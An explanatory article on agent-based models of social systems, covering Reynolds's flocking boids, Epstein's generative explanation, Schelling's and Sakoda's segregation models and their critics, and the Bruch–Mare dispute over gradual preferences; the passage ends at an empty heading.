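# Agent-based models of social systems: group patterns from individual rules, and the dispute over simplified agents

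## What an agent-based model is and what it is for

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents, who follow stated rules and affect one another. The modeller decides what the agents are like, what they do and whom they meet, and the computer calculates what happens to the group. Social scientists use the method to study segregation, riots, markets, epidemics and the spread of opinions, where nobody plans the overall result and each person's actions depend on what others have just done. Agents usually represent people, but they can also represent households, firms or animals.

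Each agent has a state, meaning the facts about it that can change during the simulation, such as its position, its savings or whether it has caught a disease. It also has rules that determine what it does next from what it can observe. In the classic models the agents are rule-based, meaning that the modeller writes explicit instructions or formulas that fix their behaviour. The modeller also decides who meets whom (neighbours on a grid, contacts in a network or randomly chosen pairs) and in what order the agents act. The order can change the result, because agents that act at the same moment all react to the same situation, while agents that take turns react to what earlier ones have just done. Most models also contain random draws, for instance in the starting positions, so one run shows only one possible history. Modellers therefore run the same program many times with fresh draws and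 look at the spread of outcomes.

The agents in these models don't need to be clever. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, described the typical agent as having limited information and computing power, interacting mainly with its neighbours, and acting without a central controller. The agents also differ from one another, whereas much of macroeconomics uses a single "representative" household to represent everybody.

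### A flock without a leader

A good first example comes from computer animation. Scripting the path of every bird in a flock is tedious, and the birds tend to collide. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, simulated the birds instead. Each "boid", as he called them, has a position, a heading and a speed, and follows three rules, here in order of priority:

- **Separation:** avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
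- **Alignment:** match their speed and heading.
- **Cohesion:** stay close to them.

"Nearby" means inside a sphere around the boid, and a flockmate's influence falls off with distance. One pass through the simulation loop then goes like this:

1. The program finds the boid's neighbours and weights each of them by distance.
2. Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction: away from a neighbour that is too close, towards the neighbours' velocity, or towards the centre of their positions.
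3. The program combines the requests into a single acceleration.
4. The boid turns and moves a short distance along its new course.
5. Once the program has done this for every boid, it advances the clock by one frame and starts again.

For step 3, Reynolds first took a weighted average of the requests, which worked "pretty well" until a boid met an obstacle. Two urgent requests to turn in opposite directions would largely cancel out, and the boid would fly into the obstacle. So he gave each boid a maximum acceleration and divided it among the rules in order of priority. If the maximum is 1, separation requests 0.7 and alignment requests 0.5, then separation gets 0.7, alignment gets the remaining 0.3, and cohesion gets nothing until the other two request less than 1 in total.

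Reynolds started the boids at random positions, with random headings and speeds. Everything after that was deterministic, so he could replay a run exactly by restarting the random number generator. Boids that began too close together burst apart. Scattered ones gathered into small flocks, which merged when they met, and soon the members of a flock were all heading the same way at about the same speed. A flock could split to go round both sides of an obstacle, because each boid only had to stay near its neighbours. In an earlier version, each boid had more information and steered for the centre of the whole flock. The result was much less like a flock, because widely scattered boids all converged on one point at once.

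The flock splits and rejoins, although no boid leads it and no rule describes this behavior. The usual word for this is *emergence*, the appearance of a group pattern that no individual's rule describes or sets as a goal. Epstein has used the word but distrusts it, because the British philosophers who made it popular in the 1920s meant something that nobody could explain even in principle. A simulated flock can be explained in principle, because every run is a deduction from the rules and the starting positions, though it is too long for anyone to want to do by hand.

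A *mechanism* is the chain of individual actions and interactions that produces the group pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) takes its definition from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who requires the parts and their interactions to be responsible for the phenomenon, not merely to accompany it. For example, a barometer reading accompanies a change in the weather and helps to forecast it, but does not cause it.

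Many mechanisms that interest social scientists contain a *feedback loop*, in which the result of earlier actions changes later ones. The flock has two, and the first amplifies alignment. When a boid turns to match its neighbours, the flock's heading becomes slightly more uniform, which turns the next boid more strongly. The second steadies the spacing between boids. Cohesion pulls a boid inward more strongly as it strays, and separation pushes it away when it comes too close to others. Reynolds found that boids settle where the pull and the push balance, rather than oscillating indefinitely.

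### Why not use a regression, or equations for averages?

A regression on group data relates one total or average to another, such as a city's unemployment rate to its crime rate. It may predict very well, but it leaves out the individual people. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, argued that an agent-based modeller needs to explain the regression equation itself, by showing why individuals who know nothing of the city's averages behave in ways that produce the relationship between those averages.

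Equations for averages go a step further, because they describe change over time. In the standard epidemic equations a population of N people contains S who can still catch the disease and I who have it, and the number of infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

where β measures how readily the infection passes on and γ how fast people recover. The equation treats the population as perfectly mixed, so that every susceptible person runs the same risk, βI/N, at any moment. An agent-based version gives each person a household, a workplace and perhaps a fear of vaccines.

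An agent-based model and an equation-based model can produce the same infection curve, as Epstein grants. If only the curve matters, the equations are the better tool because they take far less computation and are easier to check. Simulating agents is worth the extra work when the question concerns individuals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could use equations to calculate how many people had to accept a vaccine for herd immunity, but not to work out how people who were frightened or misinformed would come to accept it.

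An agent-based model needs individuals that influence one another. In *From Factors to Actors*, Macy and Willer (2001) describe the "microsimulations" of the 1970s, which followed samples of people or firms through time to forecast the effects of policies. Those individuals never influenced one another, so they could not have formed a group pattern such as a flock. Macy and Willer also say that agent-based modelling suits processes without central coordination. If a law or a ministry produces the pattern, a model that starts from neighbours copying neighbours may miss the main cause.

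*Calibration* means setting a model's parameters, such as the radius of a boid's neighbourhood, so that the model agrees with data. With enough parameters, a model can fit the data even if it represents its target badly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, repeat John von Neumann's joke that four parameters would let him fit an elephant and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. A calibrated model therefore also needs *validation*, which means checking whether it represents its target well enough for its stated purpose.

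Whether Reynolds's model is good enough depends on its purpose. He wanted convincing animation. He admitted that success was hard to measure objectively, but offered as evidence that many viewers recognised a flock at once, which is enough for a film. A biologist would want more. *Diffusion and Topological Neighbours in Flocks of Starlings* (Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt, 2015) reports from earlier field studies that real starlings adjust their movement to their six or seven closest neighbours, whereas a boid responds to every other boid within a fixed distance. The boid rule has the wrong form for starlings, and changing the distance cannot correct it, because a boid loses neighbours when the flock spreads out and a starling keeps them.

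### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein's 1999 article gave the field its motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." On this view, to explain a social regularity, a researcher places a population of differing agents in a suitable environment, lets them interact under simple local rules, and checks whether the regularity appears. If it does not, the researcher rejects those rules as an explanation.

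The motto covers only how patterns form. An economist can prove that a certain set of prices is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by departing from it. Epstein accepts that such a proof arguably explains why the prices persist. But it doesn't show how ordinary buyers and sellers reached those prices, or whether they could do so within a lifetime.

A successful simulation shows that a mechanism is *sufficient* to produce a pattern, but not that it is the mechanism *at work* in the world, because different rules can give the same pattern. Epstein denied from the start that growing a pattern is enough to explain it, though people often read the motto backwards to mean this. His example is a mathematical recipe that draws a very lifelike fern in an order no fern grows in, with the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then the tip again. Zhao and colleagues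 borrow another example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, though hardly anyone multiplies like that in their head.

In an influential model from physics, each individual aligns its direction with its neighbours', and the group shifts from disorder to a common march once it is dense enough. Laboratory experiments with young desert locusts seemed to confirm this. But crowded locusts also tend to move in a more orderly way, so it is hard to tell whether an individual responds to density or to order. Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, separated the two by putting real locusts into a virtual swarm. How well a locust joined the march depended on how uniformly the virtual locusts moved, and their number had no significant effect.

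Then came a sharper test. The researchers placed a locust midway between two bands marching in parallel. If locusts align with their neighbours, it should march along with both. Mostly it headed straight for one band or the other. The alignment rule grows a marching swarm, and locusts do march in swarms, but they do not follow the rule. (Starlings may be different; the experiment concerns locusts.)

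Epstein calls it "an embarrassment of riches" when several rules reproduce the same group pattern, and says modellers should choose between them as scientists do in any other field, by collecting new data on the individuals or running experiments. This is right in principle, but such studies are much harder to arrange for a riot or a housing market than for an insect. Modellers also have no systematic way to list the rival rules. A rule cannot be varied step by step as a number can, because, as Epstein observed in 1999, nobody can say whether "attack a neighbour if he's green" or "attack a neighbour if he's smaller than you" is the smaller departure from "never attack neighbours".

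Researchers can test some causal explanations inside a simulation. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran matched pairs of simulations that differed only in whether the agents had one extra rule. They used language-model agents, whose choices come from prompting a large language model, and the rule was a sentence in the prompt. Of 23 candidate rules across four simulated settings, 12 had a clear effect in the direction the researchers had predicted. They also read the logs of what the agents did and found that, in a setting meant to show generosity spreading from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners gave. Contagion could not have caused those first-round changes. Matched runs establish what causes what within a simulation, but Liu and colleagues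 say that evidence from real people is still needed.

The distinction matters when someone uses a model to choose a policy. A model that reproduces a pattern through the wrong mechanism may keep doing so while conditions stay the same, but a policy changes those conditions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a good match with past data then gives little assurance that the model's predictions will be right.

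### Uses other than prediction

Epstein (2008) argues that a model can explain something without predicting it. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but doesn't tell anyone when the next one will strike. In his experience, people ask whether a model can predict as soon as they hear of it. *Why Model?* lists sixteen other reasons to build one, starting with explanation. Several more also concern research: guiding data collection, bringing out a system's core dynamics, suggesting analogies between systems, raising new questions, testing how robust an accepted theory is, exposing received wisdom that conflicts with the data, and showing that something apparently simple is complex or the reverse. A model can also help with decisions by putting plausible bounds on outcomes, showing where the main uncertainties lie, offering options during a crisis, revealing trade-offs and disciplining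 a policy debate. The remaining three reasons are educational: training practitioners, informing the public and encouraging a scientific habit of mind.

This list of uses is broad enough that a modeller whose forecast failed could claim the model had another purpose. But different uses require different standards of evidence. A model that raises a question need not match any data, while one that puts bounds on next month's hospital admissions should. Epstein says he avoids the word "validate", but he wants modellers to write down their assumptions so that others can calibrate them, vary them and replicate the results. He points out that someone who argues about an epidemic without a written model is still using one in their head, which nobody else can check.

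Researchers usually date the field from 1971, when the economist Thomas Schelling published a checkerboard model in which mild preferences about neighbours produced segregated neighbourhoods. The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling* notes that the social scientist James Sakoda had devised a checkerboard model of social interaction earlier. Personal computers made such work easy in the 1980s, and researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems in New Mexico, took it up late in that decade. The field grew quickly during the 1990s and early 2000s and acquired its own journal and scholarly association, but it stalled after 2010. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to the abundance of digital data, which drew social scientists towards statistical analysis and made them less patient with models whose rules rested on the modeller's hunches; other researchers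 often could not replicate the results, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Language models have since revived the field because they let researchers build agents that talk, remember and plan.

Three questions are useful for assessing any agent-based model. First, which mechanism does it identify, and is there evidence that the mechanism operates outside the computer? Second, what can it predict, if anything? Modellers of epidemics and economies still dispute this. Third, would the result change if the agents were simpler, or if they could reason and remember as people do?

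## Schelling's checkerboard: mild preferences and segregated neighbourhoods

Thomas Schelling was a Harvard economist known for his work on nuclear strategy when he became curious about how people sort themselves by race. Hegselmann (2017) recounts in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* that Schelling began with pencil and paper on an aeroplane and later pushed his son's coins around the coffee table. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked what happens when everyone cares somewhat about the colour of their neighbours and nobody organises who lives where. Working by hand, in steps a reader can check, he found that people can end up much more separated than any of them wanted.

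### Seventy people in a line

Schelling turned a column of random digits into a row of 35 stars and 35 zeros, depending on whether each digit was odd or even. Each symbol stands for a person. A person's neighbourhood is the four people on each side, and everyone wants at least four of those eight to be of their own kind. People near the ends of the row have fewer neighbours but still want at least half to be of their own kind. At the start, 26 people are discontented, 12 stars and 14 zeros.

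The 26 discontented people take turns from left to right. Each moves to the nearest point where half the neighbours will be like them, and squeezes in between the two people there. Anyone whose neighbourhood has improved in the meantime stays put, and anyone who has become discontented waits until the original 26 have had their turns. Nobody tries to guess what the others will do. The star second from the left goes first. It passes six people and stops between a zero and a star, where two of the four neighbours on each side are stars.

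After this round eight people are newly discontented. They take their turns, and then everybody is content. At the start the row switched between stars and zeros 38 times, and the longest unbroken run was five people. Now there are only six clusters, with an average of about 12 people: 8 zeros, 15 stars, 10 zeros, 15 stars, 16 zeros and 6 stars. Between them the 70 people count 540 neighbours, of whom 440, or 81.5%, are of their own kind. This is easy to verify. Where two clusters meet, ten pairs of unlike people stand within four places of each other. Five boundaries make 50 pairs, and each pair counts twice, once from each side, so 100 of the 540 neighbours are unlike. (Schelling's hand slipped somewhere, since the final row has 34 zeros and 36 stars, but the count depends only on the boundaries.)

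A mixed row could also have met these demands. Alternating star, zero, star, zero would give everyone exactly half their neighbours of their own kind, and so would alternating pairs. But each person who moves goes to a spot where their own kind has already clustered by chance, which makes the cluster larger. Thirty of the 70 people finish with no unlike neighbours, including any who would have liked a mixed street as long as they weren't outnumbered.

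Schelling then removed 17 of the zeros at random. All 18 remaining zeros were discontented, and after one round they formed a single block. A smaller minority forms larger clusters because, in a random arrangement, few places have enough of its members for others to join.

### The board

In two dimensions, Schelling used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. He scattered 138 stars and zeros at random over its 208 squares and left the rest vacant so that people could move. The neighbourhood is now the eight surrounding squares, and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be like them. At the start, on average, 53% of a zero's neighbours are zeros and 46% of a star's neighbours are stars, and 43 people are discontented. They move one at a time to the nearest vacant square that satisfies them.

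When Schelling worked outwards from the centre of the board, zeros ended with five-sixths like neighbours and stars with four-fifths. The number of people with no unlike neighbours rose from 13 to 54. When he started again from the same position and worked down from the upper left corner, the sorting went further, and two-thirds of the people had no unlike neighbours. Blocks formed in both runs, but the order of moves decided where they formed and how large they grew. This is *path dependence*, meaning that early and often accidental events affect the final outcome.

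Segregation grows through an amplifying feedback loop. Suppose a star leaves a mixed block for one with more stars. The stars left behind lose a like neighbour and the zeros in the new block gain an unlike one, so some of either group may fall below half. If they leave, they unsettle others in the same way. The zeros in the old block and the stars in the new one are more comfortable, so they are less likely to leave. Each move therefore makes both blocks more uniform, and the process stops only when everyone is content.

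Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, call this chain of moves an avalanche and trace it to the few people who happen to start in lopsided surroundings. More people start this way when neighbourhoods are small, because the mix among eight neighbours varies by chance far more than the mix among several hundred. Each arrival or departure also changes the mix more in a small neighbourhood.

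### A third or a half?

A person moves when their share of like neighbours is below a *threshold*. With equal numbers of stars and zeros, Schelling found striking segregation at a threshold of one half, with more than four like neighbours for every unlike one. At about one third, segregation was slight, and the ratio was below 1.5 to one. With a higher threshold, more people are discontented at the start, each mover goes to a place with more of their own kind, and more of the people who were content move in response. These effects compound, so segregation rises steeply between thresholds of about 35% and 50%.

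Popular accounts often leave out this distinction. According to FlowingData's *Understanding segregation with a simulation* (2014), wanting "even a small percentage" of neighbours of one's own race can lead to segregation. In *Parable of the Polygons*, an interactive explainer by Vi Hart and Nicky Case, triangles and squares want to move if less than a third of their neighbours are like them. The blog kottke.org recommended the explainer and described the outcome as "extreme segregation".

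Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. Neighbours come in whole numbers, and many squares are vacant, so a modeller must decide what "a third" means for someone with four neighbours or seven. Schelling's rule required one like neighbour for someone with four or fewer neighbours and two for someone with five or more, which he reckoned averaged about a third.

| Number of neighbours | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
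|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like neighbours needed, Schelling's "about one-third" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Like neighbours needed, strict third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Like neighbours needed, half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Schelling's row is exactly what a modern program would apply with its threshold set to 25%, and his result at that setting agrees with later work. For *The Math of Segregation* (American Scientist, 2013), Brian Hayes ran the version of the model supplied with NetLogo, a programming language for agent-based models. At thresholds of 25% or less, the final map looked much like the random start.

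When Boke and colleagues programmed Schelling's own rule, with eight surrounding squares and moves to the nearest satisfactory vacancy, segregation began at a threshold of about 0.3. For someone with at most eight neighbours, this is the same as a strict third, because no possible share lies between two-sevenths and one-third. The retellings are therefore right about small neighbourhoods with strict rounding, but wrong about large ones. In neighbourhoods with a radius of ten squares (some 300 squares in all), segregation began at about 0.35 if people searched the whole board at random, and at about 0.45 if they took the nearest satisfactory square. People who move only a short way keep many of the same neighbours, so they disturb only the area around them.

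Unequal group sizes also matter. Schelling put two stars on the board for every zero and had everyone want at least two like neighbours, which averaged about 35% of their neighbours. The zeros went from having about one like neighbour for every two unlike ones to having two like neighbours for every unlike one.

Which variant is closest to a real city depends partly on how far people look when they judge a neighbourhood. Hayes cites a study of Chicago census records by Markus Möbius and Tanya Rosenblat, who estimated that the radius may be as small as 150 metres, and this favours the small-neighbourhood versions. (What people say they want from their neighbours, and whether more realistic movers still segregate, are questions for the next section.)

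Weaker demands can produce more segregation than stronger ones. According to American Scientist, George Barmpalias, Richard Elwes and Andy Lewis-Pye proved this for people arranged in a ring, where unhappy people of opposite colours swap places. When the share of same-colour neighbours people demand is below about 0.353, hardly anything happens. Just above that threshold, large single-colour blocks form that are longer than those at one half. Weaker demands start fewer blocks, so each has more room to grow before it meets a block of the other colour.

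At very high thresholds, mixing can return. In the NetLogo version, people who want well over three-quarters of their neighbours to be alike keep moving and never settle, so the board stays mixed even though everybody is dissatisfied. If people move only to squares that satisfy them fully, they find almost none, and most stay where they started. Boke and colleagues found that this mixing disappears if people accept any improvement.

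These comparisons come from a *robustness check*, which reruns a model with changed assumptions to see whether the result holds. Of the 54 sets of rules that Boke and colleagues tried, 14 switched once from mixed to segregated as the threshold rose, 20 switched and then switched back, and 10 stayed mixed throughout. The outcome for the other 10 depended on how far people searched. Schelling's qualitative finding holds in many of the variants, but the threshold at which it appears depends on the rules. A claim such as "a third is enough" therefore means little without the neighbourhood size and the rule for moving.

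### One map, several motives

So far everyone has objected to being outnumbered, but Schelling also tried people who had no objection to the other group at all. Each wanted three neighbours of their own kind among the eight surrounding squares and treated an unlike neighbour exactly like a vacant square, so they would have been content with five unlike neighbours. Just over 75% of neighbours still ended up alike, and 38% of people had no unlike neighbours, almost the same as when everyone demanded that half their neighbours be like them. The people who wanted only three moved away from the other group unintentionally, while looking for others of their own kind.

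He reached a similar result without a board. In his "bounded-neighbourhood" model there is one area with a fixed boundary, and people respond to its overall mix. Suppose 100 white people would like to live there. The most tolerant would accept two Black residents for every white one, the least tolerant would accept none, and the others are spread evenly in between. The N most tolerant white people will then stay together as long as the number of Black residents is no more than

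2N(1 − N/100)

Now suppose 50 Black people have the same spread of tolerance, so that the M most tolerant of them accept up to 2M(1 − M/50) white residents. Twenty-five of each could live together contentedly. However, other white people would be content there too, and they move in. The expression 2M(1 − M/50) is never greater than 25, so once a 26th white resident arrives, no group of Black residents of any size is entirely content. The least tolerant leaves, which makes the mix worse for those who remain, and the process continues until the area is all white. From other starting points it can become all Black. (Models of riots use similar reasoning about individual limits.)

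Schelling built this model for people who preferred their own colour. He then noticed that it worked equally well for people who preferred a mixed neighbourhood but would leave if they became too small a minority, because both kinds of people have the same limits and so produce the same outcome.

This is why nobody can tell from a map of where residents live what they want. In *Models of Segregation*, the RAND Corporation memorandum that became the 1971 article, Schelling (1969) set out to ask how far one can infer preferences from segregation. A segregated map is compatible with hostility, a wish for company, or a liking for diversity that stops short of accepting minority status. Economists who want to identify the motives need other evidence, and they must also decide which neighbours count. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, say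 that empirical work has overwhelmingly assumed that people respond to the racial mix of a location itself and has ignored the areas nearby. They combine Schelling's two models and compare them with data from more than 100 US metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000.

The Society Pages, a sociology site, says that mild preferences also produce integration when people are comfortable with 90% like neighbours but reject 100%. But when Schelling gave people on the board an upper as well as a lower limit on like neighbours, they needed many more moves to settle, and he warned that more of them might never be satisfied. The majority had to share a limited number of minority neighbours, and patches of empty squares formed where neither group wanted to live. On the line, people who wanted two or three unlike neighbours but refused to be outnumbered competed for places near the edge of their own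 cluster, and the clusters stayed as they were.

### Sakoda's earlier board

James Sakoda put social groups on a checkerboard before Schelling did. During the Second World War the US government detained Sakoda, a young social psychologist, along with the other Japanese Americans of the West Coast. His 1949 dissertation analysed relations between administrators and inmates at the Minidoka camp in Idaho, and an appendix described a game in which red and black checkers approach their own colour and withdraw from the other. Sakoda published a computerised version in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Schelling's article appeared in the second. Hegselmann finds no sign that either man knew of the other's work.

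Sakoda's model is the more general of the two. Each group has one attitude towards its own members and another towards the other group, and each attitude has a value V, usually +1, 0 or −1. A person scores a square by adding up V/√d for everyone else on the board, where d is the distance from the square to each person, and moves to the best square within reach. Changing the attitudes produces quite different arrangements. In one of Sakoda's examples, which bears on the problem of motives, people who are indifferent to their own group and dislike the other group end up in much the same arrangement as people who like their own group and dislike the other.

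Hegselmann derives Schelling's model from Sakoda's by making two changes. He counts only the eight surrounding squares, all equally, and he lets people settle for any square that scores at least zero instead of seeking the best. With +1 for like and −1 for unlike neighbours, a square scores at least zero exactly when half or more of the neighbours are alike, which is Schelling's standard rule. With +1 for like, 0 for unlike and a required score of 3, people need three like neighbours however many unlike ones they have, as do Schelling's people who only want company. Whether this makes Schelling's model a special case of Sakoda's depends on how essential one thinks the two altered rules were. Hegselmann says it does if the attitudes are central to Sakoda's model.

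Yet Google Scholar finds only two citations of Sakoda's article in its first ten years. Hegselmann attributes this mostly to practical differences. Anyone with a handful of coins could run Schelling's model in minutes and watch the clusters form. Sakoda's model needed a computer, because every decision involved adding up fractions over the whole board, and his IBM 1130 had no screen to show the result. Very few sociologists could program, and most of those who could were interested in statistics. Sakoda mainly promoted a programming language he had written. Schelling was already eminent, wrote extremely well, and repeatedly presented his model as a contribution to one of the most contested issues in American politics. By the time cheap personal computers with screens arrived in the 1980s, the people who bought them knew Schelling's model but not Sakoda's. Sakoda, who was known mainly for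 his origami, died in 2005, the year Schelling received the Nobel Prize in economics.

### Law, lending and organised exclusion

The most serious complaint about the checkerboard is that it makes segregation look natural. Bier (2018), in *The Simple Societies of Complex Models*, contrasts it with redlining, the practice by which government and lenders kept Black Americans out of white areas. In Chicago in the 1930s, a neighbourhood with any Black residents went into the lowest mortgage class, whatever their incomes, and the Federal Housing Administration then granted no loans there. Lenders also turned down Black families who wanted to buy in white areas, and white residents attacked families who moved in. On the checkerboard, everyone has equal power and can take any vacant square. Bier objects that this presents segregation as a choice among equals and leaves out racism. The finished map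 would look the same if one group had forbidden the other to cross certain lines. Schelling himself argued that a segregated pattern does not reveal the motives behind it, which counts against using his model to explain what happened.

Bier goes too far in arguing that if one group is completely tolerant, the other can segregate itself only by coercion. Bier's example is a group that insists on 100% like neighbours, whose members would struggle to find a satisfactory square whatever the other group wanted. A group with moderate demands could still gather on vacant squares. The tolerant group would then have fewer unlike neighbours without any of its members moving or being coerced.

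Some retellings do give grounds for the complaint. City Observatory, a website on urban policy, lists subsidised mortgages, redlining, racial violence and restrictive covenants as the usual explanation of American segregation, then calls Schelling's explanation "a much simpler answer".

Schelling never offered his model as a replacement for other explanations of segregation. At the beginning of the 1971 article he names two main processes that he is leaving out. One is organised action, "legal or illegal, coercive or merely exclusionary". The other is the largely economic process that separates rich from poor and, because of income differences, many Black people from white people. Because organised segregation involves civil rights and economic segregation involves social equity, he says his own subject "might be put in third place". He is ranking the three by how much they should concern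 society, and explicitly leaves open which accounts for most of the separation. He also considers the role of lenders when he discusses how neighbourhoods change. If sales and lending agencies have refused Black buyers in white areas, and relax once a few Black families have entered one neighbourhood, they direct all the blocked demand there.

That answers the charge that Schelling ignored institutions, but not the whole objection. He admits that the boundaries between the three processes are blurred, and that fear of sanctions can coerce people whether or not the fear is justified. A Black family in the 1950s might have wanted Black neighbours because it expected a brick through the window anywhere else. In the checkerboard model, this would count as a preference, just as a taste for company would. Because the model takes preferences as given, it cannot show how much of them comes from past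 exclusion, or how much of a real city's segregation is due to free choice. Institutions can be added to the model's rules, as Tsai does with federal redlining in an undergraduate thesis. But the modeller then has to find out from history who could move where, and that history provides much of the explanation.

*The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook page, calls the model "extremely beautiful" and says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation as practised in America. The claim about origins is close to right. As the previous section explained, reproducing a pattern in a simulation shows only that a mechanism could produce it, and the historical record shows that another mechanism was at work in American segregation.

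The model is more useful for explaining what happens after the laws change. In 1968 Congress banned refusing to sell or rent a home to someone because of race. Schelling's argument implies that such a law might not be enough to end segregation. If people dislike being a very small minority, a fully segregated city is stable however it came about, because nobody wants to be the first to move into the other group's area. Similarly, he says economic segregation could create a pattern that outlasts the income differences behind it.

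Real neighbourhoods are less fixed than those on Schelling's checkerboard. Hayes grew up in an all-white suburb just outside Philadelphia, across a creek from a part of the city that was almost entirely Black. By the 2010 census, his old block group was two-thirds African-American, while the neighbourhood across the creek was still only 1% white. The checkerboard cannot produce this change because nobody moves once everyone is content.

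## Does segregation survive more realistic movers?

Schelling's movers are either content with a neighbourhood or not. A mover who wants at least half of their neighbours to be like them is as unhappy with 25% as with 45%, and as happy with 55% as with 100%. Real people presumably notice these differences. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) replaced the threshold with preferences that change gradually with the share of similar neighbours, took some of those preferences from surveys, and reported that strong segregation disappeared. But the program had an error, and correcting it reversed part of the result.

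### Gradual preferences

The surveys came partly from Detroit, where interviewers in 1976 and 1992 showed people cards with drawings of 15 houses. The respondent's house was in the middle, and each card showed a different mix of Black and white families around it. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would move into such a neighbourhood if they found an attractive, affordable house there. In 1976, 71% of white respondents would move into a neighbourhood that was 7% Black, half into one that was 21% Black, 26% into one that was 36% Black and 16% into one that was 57% Black. By 1992 the last two figures had risen to over 40% and about 28%. White respondents' willingness to move in fell steadily as the Black share rose, with no sudden drop. Black respondents mostly wanted a mixture. Almost all of them accepted neighbourhoods where neither group dominated, but in 1992 only 28% would have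 moved into an all-white one.

A whole group's curve could be smooth even if individuals had sharp thresholds at different points. Bruch and Mare looked for distinct types of respondent within each group and found that every type responded gradually. They also used a survey from Los Angeles and Boston in which people filled in a blank card with their ideal neighbours, and again found no threshold. This is reasonable evidence, though five cards per person in Detroit are too few to show much about the shape of any one person's preferences.

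Their simulated city is a grid of 500 by 500 homes, 15% of them vacant, with equal numbers of Black and white residents spread evenly at the start. A person's neighbourhood is the 24 surrounding squares. At each step the program picks one person at random, who compares their present home with every vacant one and chooses by a weighted lottery. The chance of choosing place j is

P(j) = exp(β·F(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β·F(xₖ))

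where xⱼ is the share of like neighbours at place j, F turns that share into a desirability, and the sum runs over all the places on offer. For a threshold, F is 1 when at least half the neighbours are alike and 0 otherwise. For the simplest gradual preference, F is just the share x.

β sets how much people's choices depend on preference rather than chance. At β = 0, people ignore their neighbours and are equally likely to choose any place. With a gradual preference and β = 1, they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose a place with only like neighbours as a place with none. At β = 3, they are about 20 times as likely. At β = 55, the highest value Bruch and Mare tried, people practically always choose the best place available.

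To measure segregation, Bruch and Mare divided the grid into tracts of 100 homes and calculated the index of dissimilarity, the share of either group that would have to move for every tract to have the same mix. It runs from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (completely separate). After a million steps, the threshold city was highly segregated, while the index for gradual preferences with β = 1 had levelled off at about 0.1. The survey preferences gave almost the same figure. They also reported that values of β from 5 to 55 made no real difference.

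They explained the result by a feedback loop that works against segregation. Suppose a few white people happen to move into a mostly Black area. If preferences are gradual, the area becomes slightly more attractive to other white people and slightly less attractive to its Black residents, so more white people arrive, more Black people leave, and the area becomes mixed. If everyone has a threshold of one half, the white share is still well below it and the Black share well above it, so the area's appeal doesn't change for either group and the newcomers don't attract others.

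### The replication

In *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2007), van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy first objected to the choice of β = 1. If half of the vacant homes are in neighbourhoods below a person's threshold, the chance of choosing one of them is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Bruch and Mare had called this a "small probability", but it is about midway between the 0% chance for Schelling's people and the 50% chance for people who ignore race.

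They then rebuilt the model with the same grid, 15% of homes vacant and a million steps. Their results disagreed with the published ones. They suspected their own program, so they had different programmers write two versions in different languages, and both gave the same results. At β = 1, gradual preferences left the city mixed, as Bruch and Mare had said, but from β = 2 upwards they produced segregation. Raising β from 1 to 55 increased the index by 0.53 for gradual preferences and by 0.25 for thresholds, and above about β = 5 gradual preferences segregated the city more than thresholds did. The preferences from the surveys also produced strong segregation.

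The survey result makes sense once one looks at the curves that Bruch and Mare had fitted. For white respondents in Los Angeles and Boston, the exponent in the choice formula is 11.1x + 0.4x², which is almost a straight line with a β of about 11. That is far above the values at which a city stays mixed. (It comes from people filling in cards, and they may be less consistent when they choose a real home.)

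The importance of β is easier to see in a city with only two neighbourhoods, which Bruch and Mare had analysed in an appendix and van de Rijt and colleagues reduced to one equation. Let m be the share of white people who live in neighbourhood 1, and suppose the same share of Black people live in neighbourhood 2. Because the groups are of equal size, m is also the white share of neighbourhood 1, and the white share of neighbourhood 2 is 1 − m. Everyone chooses again in each round, with gradual preferences, so the next value of m is

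m′ = exp(βm) / (exp(βm) + exp(β(1 − m)))

An even mix, m = 0.5, always reproduces itself, but it may not survive a small disturbance. Differentiating the equation shows that, close to the even mix, each round multiplies any deviation by β/2. Suppose 51% of white people happen to live in neighbourhood 1. With β = 1, the share falls to 50.5% in the next round, and the deviation dies away. With β = 3, the share rises to 51.5%, then 52.2%, and keeps growing until it reaches about 93%. It stops there because exp(3 × 0.93) is about 16.3, exp(3 × 0.07) is about 1.23, and 16.3/(16.3 + 1.23) is 0.93 again.

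Up to β = 2, only the even mix is stable. Above that value, the even mix is unstable and the city settles into one of two segregated arrangements, with most white people in one neighbourhood or the other. If the city begins completely segregated and β = 1, the share of white people in one neighbourhood falls from 100% to 73%, 61% and 56% on its way to an even mix, which is the cascade that Bruch and Mare described. With β = 3, it falls only to 93%. The mechanism they found is real, but it works only when people choose almost at random.

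### What Bruch and Mare conceded

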